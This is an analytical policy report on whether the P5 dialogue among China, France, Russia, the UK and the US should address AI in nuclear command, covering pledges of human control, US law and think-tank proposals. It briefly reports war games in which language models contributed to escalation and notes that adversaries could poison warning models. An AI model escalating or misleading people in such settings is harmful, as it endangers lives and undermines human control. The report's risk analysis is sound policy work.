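# Should the P5 process of the nuclear-weapon states take up AI and nuclear risk?

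## How the P5 process works and where AI enters nuclear command

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article IX limits that status to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

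The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, hence the label "P5". The P5 process is an informal and mostly private dialogue among their officials on nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and NPT business. Some researchers now want it to take up artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what sort of body the process is and partly on where AI enters those systems.

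### An informal body with a thin record

The P5 process grew out of a British offer in February 2008, when Des Browne, then defence secretary, proposed hosting a technical conference of the five states' nuclear laboratories on how to verify disarmament. By the time the five met in London on 3–4 September 2009, the agenda had widened and most of the participants were policy people, according to Hoell and Persbo's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), a study for the European Leadership Network (ELN). The process is usually dated from that conference. Countryman's *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) dates it from 2010, because the meetings became regular after that year's NPT Review Conference, while Berger and Chalmers's *The Art of the Possible* (2014) puts the first gathering in 2007.

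One of the five states chairs the process at a time, usually for about a year, and organises its meetings. The five held ten formal conferences between 2009 and 2021, according to the documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They held none in 2017 or 2018, when relations had soured and neither France nor Russia hosted one. "Principals" (officials at the level of under-secretary or deputy foreign minister) also meet, as do ambassadors in Geneva and Vienna and expert groups on particular subjects. Officials who spoke to Hoell and Persbo warned against looking for a fixed structure in the process. The five agreed their first formal workplan only in 2019, and one official cautioned that there might never be another.

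The five decide by consensus, and Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, complains that disputes over timing, venue, agenda and rank have long given them an excuse to avoid more intensive work. Outsiders see little of the process. The public record consists of joint statements, short national press notices and briefings to other NPT members, and Browne himself came to call the group "a cartel". None of the five governments had described the content of the latest session, held in October 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) appeared.

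Their joint products are modest. The longest-running is a glossary of nuclear terms, led by China. The idea grew out of US–Soviet treaty talks, where the two sides could read the same term differently. Berger and Chalmers report that by 2013 the group had cut more than 2,000 proposed terms to a shortlist of a few hundred. The first edition came out in 2015, six years after the five took up the idea, and some non-nuclear-weapon states objected that it borrowed existing definitions and left out the vocabulary of disarmament. The five endorsed a second edition in December 2021. They also agreed on common headings for their national reports to the NPT and used them in 2014, but the headings were so general that China could complete its disarmament section without mentioning the size of its arsenal. Given this record, the group seems unlikely to define "human control" quickly.

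The best-known product of the P5 process is the statement of 3 January 2022, in which the five leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The sentence came from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Moniz and Nunn (2022) noted in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* that the five had never before affirmed it together. Countryman adds that each of the five insisted on extra text that diluted the statement. The leaders also wrote that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" for as long as they exist. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that press for disarmament, welcomed the statement but objected to risk reduction with no direct link to eliminating the weapons.

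In a less quoted line that is more relevant to AI, each of the five states said it intends to strengthen national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. The text does not mention AI, but a launch prompted by a faulty machine warning would clearly be unintended use.

Seven weeks later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The principals had not met as a group since December 2021, according to Countryman's March 2025 account, and later meetings involved officials two bureaucratic levels lower. The five met briefly in August and October 2022, then in Dubai on 2–3 February 2023. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai*, saw it as a sign of seriousness that every delegation there included defence-ministry and military officials as well as diplomats. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that the five met again in Cairo that June to discuss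 risk reduction and doctrines. Russia took the chair in August 2023 and, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), convened no further meetings that year. Two working-level sessions followed in 2024, in Riyadh and Geneva. China, the next chair, gathered experts in Dubai in December 2024 for what its foreign ministry called a "candid discussion" of nuclear doctrines. The United Kingdom took over in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year.

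These sessions have been useful. For three years they were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, and some participants reported better discussion at this level than among the principals. But the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) says that doctrine exchanges remained largely formal presentations, and it found no structured P5 work on AI. It also calls the process a consultative forum rather than a negotiating body, which seems right given the record above.

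### From the sensor to the launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders, and authorise and transmit launch orders. States define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that Chinese usage refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the US definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management. Most of the detail is secret. There is a fair amount of evidence for claims about older automation, but claims about newer AI are mostly inferred from conventional military programmes, missile defence and procurement notices.

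In the older, rule-based kind of AI, programmers write the rules and the system applies them predictably. Both superpowers used it in their nuclear systems during the cold war. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples and applies them to new data, which makes it more adaptable but also makes its output much harder to explain.

The first stage of nuclear command is sensing. Satellites and ground radars watch for launches, and rule-based software identifies a missile, plots its trajectory and passes the result to human operators to validate (SIPRI 2024). Machine learning is closest to entering nuclear command at this stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's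 Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Both are development projects, and neither shows that machine learning is now used in the nuclear warning system. AI may also enter through missile defence. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command wants to integrate AI with space-based tracking and interceptors, and US early-warning satellites already serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

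A sensor system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Su and colleagues point out that fear of missing a real attack may drive states to automate faster. If the system uses machine learning, an adversary can also corrupt its training data or feed it inputs designed to fool it. According to SIPRI, hardening a model against such attacks often makes it worse at recognising threats it has never seen. This is a problem for a system that might have to classify a new type of missile.

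Human operators then decide what the signal means, today with the help of semi-automated tools. Agahi writes that AI could help them by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and by spotting readings that point to a broken sensor. The second use deserves more attention than it gets, since technical faults caused several past false alarms. Recognising an attack is harder than recognising a rocket, because the same launch might be a test or the start of a war, and telling which requires political context that the sensor data do not contain. Operators may also come to trust the AI too much and skip a check, a tendency known as automation bias, or distrust it and reject a correct reading.

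The third step is advice to the leader. Automation has long helped with rapid missile targeting, but newer AI could also summarise intelligence, forecast an adversary's response or rank options. The documented experiments are for conventional military uses. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to study military uses of generative AI, including large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text). SIPRI also cites reports that China uses Baidu's Ernie Bot in combat simulations, as well as French work on models for intelligence and command. There is no public evidence that any of this AI is used to advise leaders on nuclear options.

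The case for worrying about AI at this step is stronger than the evidence that it is used there. There have been few nuclear crises, and states keep their red lines deliberately vague, so a model would have little to base its advice on. Su and colleagues report that several studies and war games have found language models contributing to escalation. AI models have become far more capable since most of that work, but the shortage of real cases remains. Opacity adds to the problem, because an officer who cannot trace a recommendation must either accept it or spend time reconstructing the reasoning, and secrecy limits who can help. A separate SIPRI paper, on military AI outside nuclear systems, argues that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. The same effect should apply to nuclear advice, though the paper does not test it there.

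Governments' pledges of human control apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no public evidence shows any of the five states preparing to hand that decision to a machine. AI affects it indirectly, through the information a leader receives from the earlier steps and the time those steps leave to decide.

Transmission is the most automated part after sensing. Rule-based systems have long helped to send launch orders and emergency messages securely. Among newer uses, cybersecurity has the best evidence. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention AI in the cybersecurity of American NC3. They also judge that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Software that detects intruders could plausibly block a genuine message or let a forged one through, and a cyberattack could slow the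 network when it is needed. These risks are inferences from how such software fails elsewhere.

The last step is execution, where missile guidance has used automation for decades. Autonomy in the delivery vehicle is newer, and the evidence for it is firmer because leaders tend to announce new weapons. In February 2024 Vladimir Putin said that Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously, was about to complete its testing stage. The American B-21 bomber is designed to fly with or without a crew. Unlike a ballistic missile, a vehicle that travels for a long time out of contact may keep acting on an order after the circumstances have changed.

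However, researchers at the Russian defence ministry, cited by SIPRI, say current models are opaque and hard to control, which they see as a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, the operators of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Some Western experts expect states to keep using rule-based systems in the nuclear domain for the same reason.

### Half an hour from launch to impact

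The danger of a false alarm depends on how a state plans to respond to a warning. Launch on warning lets a state fire after it detects an attack but before the warheads land, so that its missiles aren't destroyed on the ground. The United States and Russia have long kept that option. Chinese officials and experts interviewed by Hoell and Persbo insisted that China had no such posture. Su and colleagues warn that a state may adopt launch on warning if it fears falling behind in AI and doubts that its weapons would survive a first strike. A state confident that its weapons would survive, for example because it has submarines at sea, can wait for the first explosion before responding, so that a false alarm doesn't lead to a launch.

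An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and public accounts of American procedure commonly put the president's decision time at ten minutes or less. If it takes roughly ten minutes to detect the launch, check it against a second sensor and get the president on the line, and another ten to authenticate the order, transmit it and get the missiles out of their silos, about ten minutes are left for the decision.

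An AI-generated assessment would enter in the first block, between the sensors and the call. If it cut that block to seven minutes, the president would have thirteen. If it reported an attack with high confidence but nobody could see why, and officers spent four extra minutes finding out, the president would have six. The officers might also accept a mistaken report unchecked, and the president would then have thirteen minutes but be working from a false warning. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so each can be used to check the other. If a single model merges both streams before a human sees either, an error in the model can look like a detection confirmed by both sensors.

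Missiles launched from submarines leave less time to respond. Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that missiles from Soviet submarines off the east coast could reach the White House within six or eight minutes. In that case, the first block alone would take longer than the flight, and even the seven-minute version would leave the president a minute at most.

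## What the pledges of human control say and what they leave open

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their fullest pledge in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT Review Conference. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a shorter statement when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

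Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the statement, so the evidence for it does not come only from the American side.

### What each wording would allow

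Most of the likely uses of AI come before or after the decision, and the two wordings differ on those uses. Su and colleagues note that states have yet to define which actions must stay in human hands, so the readings in this table are interpretations of the two texts and have no official standing.

| Step | Possible use of AI | 2022 working paper | 2024 Biden–Xi statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Filtering out false missile tracks | Allowed, but people must control any critical filtering | Allowed |
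| Assessment | Judging whether a launch is an attack | Allowed as an aid to people | Allowed, even if nobody checks the result |
| Advice | Ranking options for the leader | Allowed as an aid to people | Allowed |
| Decision | Choosing to use nuclear weapons | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Transmission | Authenticating and routing the order | Allowed, but people must control critical actions | Allowed |
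| Execution | Steering an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle | Unclear once the vehicle is out of contact | Allowed after a human decision to use it |

The scope of the promise in the 2022 column depends largely on the word "critical". Software might discard missile tracks that it classes as false before anyone sees them. If that is a critical action, a person has to control it, and an officer who sees only the remaining tracks hardly controls what the software discarded. A government could still argue that the officer was involved. The three governments described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they evidently think it is compatible with the automation they already had, such as rule-based launch detection.

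A leader could decide in peacetime that a machine should fire if it detects nuclear explosions and nobody in the chain of command answers. The Biden–Xi sentence leaves open whether that choice, perhaps made years before the launch, counts as human control over the decision. The working paper deals with this case better because it would also require people to control the critical actions that inform and execute the launch.

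Neither wording would prevent a president from ordering a launch on a mistaken AI report that officers had accepted unchecked. The president would still have made the decision, which satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence. Officers would have helped inform it, so a government could claim to have kept the 2022 promise too. Another paragraph of the working paper comes closer to the problem. In it, the three governments pledge to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", but they do not specify a number of minutes.

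The five states seem to want AI mostly for the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, sees an apparent consensus among them on using AI to collect intelligence, identify objects and combine sensor data into a live picture for commanders. The Biden–Xi sentence covers none of these uses. The working paper allows them as long as people keep control of whatever is critical.

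In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That phrase usually means that a system cannot complete the action without a person. For autonomy in conventional weapons, the Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Su and colleagues describe as a lower bar. Nuclear and conventional forces share some equipment, such as early-warning satellites, so an AI tool built to the conventional standard could end up informing a nuclear decision.

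### How the nuclear clause disappeared

The United States tried to win support for the 2022 wording from states other than its two allies. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines for other states to endorse. One guideline repeated the working paper almost word for word, with "states should" in place of "we will". The press treated this guideline as a central part of the proposal. The Washington Examiner, for example, headlined its article *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

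No other country publicly signed that version (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). The United States then negotiated a new text, which about thirty states had endorsed by the beginning of November 2023. Most of the changes were small. Depp mentions that "deliberate steps" against bias became "proactive steps" and that a reference to automation bias was added. But the new text no longer contained the nuclear clause or any other mention of nuclear command and control. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, comment on the final text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the deletion, although Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the declaration.

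Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the change to signatories who feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Su and colleagues similarly report that officials from states without nuclear weapons said privately that a principle of human control might inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use the weapons. None of these writers names an official, so the explanation rests largely on sources that others cannot check. It is still plausible, because the New Agenda Coalition had a related complaint about the five leaders' statement of January 2022, and a government that wants nuclear weapons abolished has good reason not to sign a text about who should fire them.

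That objection matters little to states that already have nuclear weapons, so Depp suggested taking the dropped clause to the P5 process, where the United States would have to persuade China and Russia.

### China accepts one sentence and Russia none

China did not join the Political Declaration even after the nuclear clause was removed, though forty-five countries had joined by mid-November 2023. Analysts in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought that China preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its own military options. China is also not a party to the 2022 working paper, so the sentence from Lima is the most specific commitment on AI and nuclear use that it had accepted by the end of 2024.

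*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office (November 2025), objects to rules drawn up by "certain country blocs" and wants the United Nations to play the pivotal role. It also argues that the nuclear-weapon states differ so much in forces, policies and security environment that no risk-reduction measure can apply to them all. That argument weighs against a common P5 standard, though the white paper also calls the P5 mechanism an important platform.

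China prefers a mutual no-first-use pledge, under which none of the five would use nuclear weapons unless another state had used them first. It sent the other four a draft treaty in January 1994 and repeated the call in an NPT working paper in July 2024. In the white paper it describes its own no-first-use policy as "the most practical measure of transparency". From this point of view, the Western states are asking for human control over first use when they could renounce it.

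This argument has some merit if a state waits for the first explosion before it retaliates, but a no-first-use policy does not by itself require that. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, as saying in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". Chinese leaders might regard such a launch as retaliation, but it would be first use if the warning of an attack were false. Keeping to the policy would therefore depend on the accuracy of the sensors.

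The white paper's chapter on military AI calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This could include nuclear weapons but not warning radars, which are not weapons, and the chapter does not mention nuclear command. In the nuclear chapter, the government describes a highly centralised command under the Central Military Commission and says it is improving early warning and rapid response, but does not say whether AI has a part in any of these.

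Russia has not even gone as far as the Lima sentence. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that it had yet to express a clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. The closest they found was a December 2024 interview in the newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Karakaev said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the AI his forces were introducing, even for some routine operations, had not been fully studied. He added that the weapons needed constant human attention because of their "colossal power".

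These remarks are reassuring about the near term, and they fit what Western studies report about Russian expert opinion. But they are one commander's judgement of the technology, and the word "currently" allows for a different judgement once the technology improves. AI has improved a good deal since he spoke. A pledge would be more reassuring because it would hold even if the machines became reliable.

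Russia has also resisted attempts to define human control. In UN discussions of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, it argued that it was inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or "forms and degrees of human involvement". Russia made this argument about conventional weapons, and it may not hold the same view of nuclear ones. If it does, it might accept a sentence like the one from Lima but would probably reject any text that went through the chain step by step. The early steps matter particularly for Russia because its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists receiving data on a ballistic missile launch among the factors that bear on nuclear use.

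### What American law adds

In April and May 2023, members of Congress tried to write the principle into law by introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House and the Senate. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Congress did not pass it.

Congress did pass a weaker provision, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress" on using AI to support strategic deterrence. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the operative sentence, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress lists these safeguards as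 the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

All three concern what happens around or after the president's order. The section therefore covers "executing" but does little about "informing", the half of the 2022 pledge most relevant to false warnings. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, supports this reading. It says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. The section is also a statement of policy, without the funding cut-off that gave the 2023 bill its force.

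A later Senate bill would restore a firm prohibition. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the department to adopt AI "aggressively", in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its sponsors evidently see no conflict between the two aims, and there is none as long as the prohibition covers only the launch or detonation itself.

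The administration has emphasised adoption. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, a critic of AI in nuclear operations, quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark does not show that AI is part of the warning or launch system, since the command has plenty of other data to analyse, and it does not break either pledge. But the commander was describing work that informs decisions. If any of that work bears on nuclear use, the 2022 promise requires people to control the critical parts. Kimball worries that the speed AI makes possible will crowd out human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions.

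### Are the pledges cheap talk?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, so a listener can't tell a sincere state from an insincere one. The pledges seem open to this charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered giving a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons. It argues that elected leaders don't hand over the most important choice of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found no project that used AI for nuclear decisions.

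Saltini notes that there is no simple way to check whether a state keeps humans in charge, and that not all five nuclear-weapon states have said they do. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to check a pledge of human control they would need to see secret software and procedures, and a state could change either after they left.

Most of this is right as a criticism of the Biden–Xi sentence, but it is less convincing against the 2022 wording. Militaries do want AI to sort warning data and prepare options, and a serious reading of "informing" would restrict how they do it. The commentary also assumes that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but they may never face that choice. If a system has selected the evidence and drafted the options, its suggestion can feel like the leader's own conclusion, and Su and colleagues warn of this confusion.

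Defenders of the pledges can point to Section 1638, which Congress adopted within weeks of the Lima meeting and which will survive a change of president unless Congress alters it. The timing doesn't prove that the pledge led to the section, and Encode credits its own long engagement with the congressional committees. Legislators can also use a pledge to question their governments. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British Ministry of Defence answered that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. The answer gave little detail, but it is on the record. This benefit is much smaller in China and Russia, where no independent legislature will question the government.

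Another reply is that pledges expose the states that refuse them. The cheap-talk argument strengthens this reply, because if a state can make a promise without giving anything up, its refusal needs explaining. Depp proposed that the three Western states rally other NPT members behind their wording to put pressure on China and Russia. But a refusal has several possible explanations. China may want to avoid limits on its use of AI in early warning, or it may just dislike signing a text that three rivals wrote. The three Western states are open to the same suspicion, since in 2025 they voted with Russia against a UN resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations.

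The best reply is that governments can turn the principle into instructions. They could start from the UN debate on autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report that lists what states think a human operator needs, including enough information about the system and its surroundings, and the ability to interrupt the system or switch it off. In a nuclear warning centre, this could mean that an officer must see the raw radar and satellite data behind an AI assessment, and that no model may merge the two kinds of data before someone has looked at each. A national fail-safe review could test whether crews follow such a rule under time pressure.

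Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to cover every platform able to carry either conventional or nuclear arms. Other states could observe at least some of those platforms, unlike software in a command bunker. But Russia would have to give up or redesign Poseidon if the ban covered it, and the United States would face questions about flying the B-21 without a crew. States have a reason to refuse a pledge that is specific enough to restrict weapons they are already building.

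## What is proposed for the P5, and whether the five could deliver it

Several research bodies want the P5 to act on AI in nuclear command. Their proposals differ, and some of the main ones are addressed to other audiences, such as all nine nuclear-armed states or the US Congress.

### Proposals from ELN, SIPRI and NTI

The most detailed requests to the five come from Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the ELN funded by the US State Department. The ELN commissioned outside experts to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature on military and nuclear AI, and Saltini covered the American literature from open sources. At the second of two workshops that followed, experts from all five countries played two tabletop exercises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.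 Many players chose traditional systems over AI, for data analysis as well as early warning. Leaders seemed readier to trust AI advice when it matched what they already believed. These are impressions from two exercises, so they carry less weight than the surveys. Moscow and Beijing could also discount the report because of its American funding, although Chinese and Russian experts took part.

Saltini mainly asks the five to quickly agree a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3. She chiefly means large language models and other foundation models, which developers train on huge datasets and can adapt to many tasks. States would judge a model's risk by its technology and its role in NC3. They would assess whether people can interpret its output, how widely it applies, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, how often it makes confident errors,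 and how vulnerable it is to cyberattack. They would also consider where in NC3 it would sit and how far it would act without supervision. Choosing the best route for messages counts as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high.

A language model that advises a leader in a crisis would do badly on both counts. But Saltini offers no weights or cut-off, so the five would have to negotiate them. The categories are also open to dispute. False warnings start with sensor data, which she rates as moderate risk, but the moratorium would apply only to the areas of highest integration risk. It might therefore not cover a machine-learning filter for missile tracks. Saltini warns, however, that an opaque vision model used to analyse satellite images would be high-risk, which suggests that the final score should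 depend on more than the category.

It is also unclear when the moratorium would end. In Saltini's report, it lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved, which might never happen. In the report's summary on the ELN website, it ends once states have agreed on a comprehensive risk framework, a much easier condition to meet.

Saltini also wants the five to describe their AI risk management in national reports to the NPT, tell one another what they fear about nuclear AI, and set up a central laboratory to jointly test AI applications for weaknesses. It is hard to imagine these states sharing a laboratory when they keep secret even the types of algorithm they plan to use. For lower-risk models, she asks the five for a common position on human control, but she calls the US–China and US–Russia relationships the "paramount channels" for reducing AI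 risk. Governments would use those channels for track 1 talks on human control and over-reliance on automation, while non-government experts would hold parallel track 2 talks on testing and on how oversight works in practice.

Nikita Gryazin proposes a larger role for the P5 process in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on an appeal that Nobel laureates and others adopted in Rome that July. Gryazin wants the five to develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. At a minimum, Gryazin argues, decision-makers should know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the time and authority to disregard them. The existing pledges don't cover the case in which officers pass on a mistaken AI report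 unchecked, and these measures would help with it. But Gryazin would have nuclear-armed states begin with national reviews and bilateral crisis protocols. The ELN holds no formal policy positions, so both sets of proposals are their authors' own.

Su and colleagues at SIPRI want the P5, and potentially all nuclear-armed states, to explicitly confirm the principle of human control. They describe it as an implicit norm among the five, which credits Russia with more commitment than it has shown. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems and bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations. They say such hotlines could benefit India and Pakistan, neither of which belongs to the P5. They consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic and suggest that states start in looser settings, such as the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held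 since 2023, and the working groups of the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative. Those discussions could later lead to more focused talks, for instance among the P5.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit whose board Moniz and Nunn co-chair, concentrates on fail-safe reviews, in which an independent team periodically looks for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which NTI published in September 2026, addresses all countries with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. NTI doubts that either assumption holds for AI, so it wants a new generation of reviews that look for AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence analysis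 and targeting.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI's longer study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They addressed their recommendations to the US Congress, which they want to establish a commission on nuclear security innovation. The request to the P5 comes from the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, in a statement on NTI's website titled *Support for Space Security and Stability*. The group called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and asked the five to consider a joint statement in support of fail-safe measures around the NPT Review Conference of April 2026. That conference is over, so a joint statement would now need another occasion.

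### A trial among experts

Experts from the five countries have already discussed AI and nuclear command without their governments, in a track 2 dialogue called the Normandy P5 Initiative. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the initiative, which held four in-person roundtables and several online meetings. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, helped fund it.

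At an online meeting in June 2024, participants said that the five governments had been unable to agree on even a high-level declaration on human responsibility for nuclear use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) attributes official caution to confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk. The experts still thought a declaration was achievable if governments kept it separate from their other disputes. They were too optimistic in reasoning that all five had already made such statements, alone or in a group of three, because China had not yet made one and Russia still has not.

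The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the experts said militaries should not use neural networks at all, and certainly not in nuclear systems, because their behaviour is unpredictable. Neural networks underlie most current AI, including language models. The experts' governments are unlikely to go nearly as far. The convenors added that participants held conflicting views and that the summary was not a consensus document. The practical suggestions were more modest and included adding AI terms to the P5 glossary, setting up a channel for reporting malfunctions, holding fail-safe reviews in all five countries, and giving the subject to a recently created experts' track of the official P5 process.

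The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) built on these talks and described two ways to reach a declaration. Officials could put AI on the P5 agenda and work towards a text, or the leaders could issue a short statement and then order their officials to fill in the details. The second way resembles what happened in January 2022 and would be quicker, but all five leaders would have to agree on the wording. The framework also includes an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command, which seems far too ambitious for the P5, given that they took six years to publish a glossary.

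### Four things the five could produce

The smaller proposals come down to four possible outputs. The entries below are a judgement about what each would involve.

| Output | What the five must agree | What each must disclose | Could others check compliance? | Where it would probably stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on human control | One sentence, perhaps the one from Lima | Nothing beyond the pledge | No | Russian consent, and any attempt to cover the steps before the decision |
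| Shared definitions | The meaning of terms such as "human control" and "decision support" | Roughly how it divides a nuclear decision into steps | No, though anyone could read the text | Terms that imply a limit on AI in early warning |
| Incident notification | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how fast | That a system failed, and when | Partly, if others noticed the incident themselves | Fear of revealing a weakness |
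| Exchange on fail-safe reviews | That each state holds reviews, and which topics to discuss | Its methods and perhaps general lessons | Only whether a review took place, if there is public evidence | Secrecy, and disagreement over who counts as independent |

The joint statement is the easiest to draft, but it might weaken existing commitments. If the three Western states signed the Lima sentence alongside China and Russia, they would be joining a narrower pledge than the one they made in 2022. They would have to decide whether gaining Russia's signature justified that, and they could limit the damage by saying that their earlier pledge still applied. Each of the five might also insist on additions, as in January 2022.

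The five could develop shared definitions as they did for the glossary, but that experience suggests the work would be slow. Agreeing on a common definition of human control could take years, given Russia's position in the UN debate on autonomous weapons. The five could instead publish their national definitions side by side. This would require no compromise, and an American official could at least learn whether a Chinese counterpart counts radar software as part of nuclear command.

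Incident notification has the most direct value in a crisis. Suppose an American model misclassified a Chinese space launch as a missile attack, US forces raised their alert level, and officers found the error four minutes later. Chinese sensors might detect the alert but not the reason for it. Washington could send a short message saying that the alert followed a technical fault and had ended, without naming the model or the sensor. However, Beijing would also learn that a certain kind of launch can fool the American system, and Chinese officers might suspect that the message was meant to hide real preparations. A state would have to accept both risks within minutes, so the five would need to agree on the wording and the channel beforehand.

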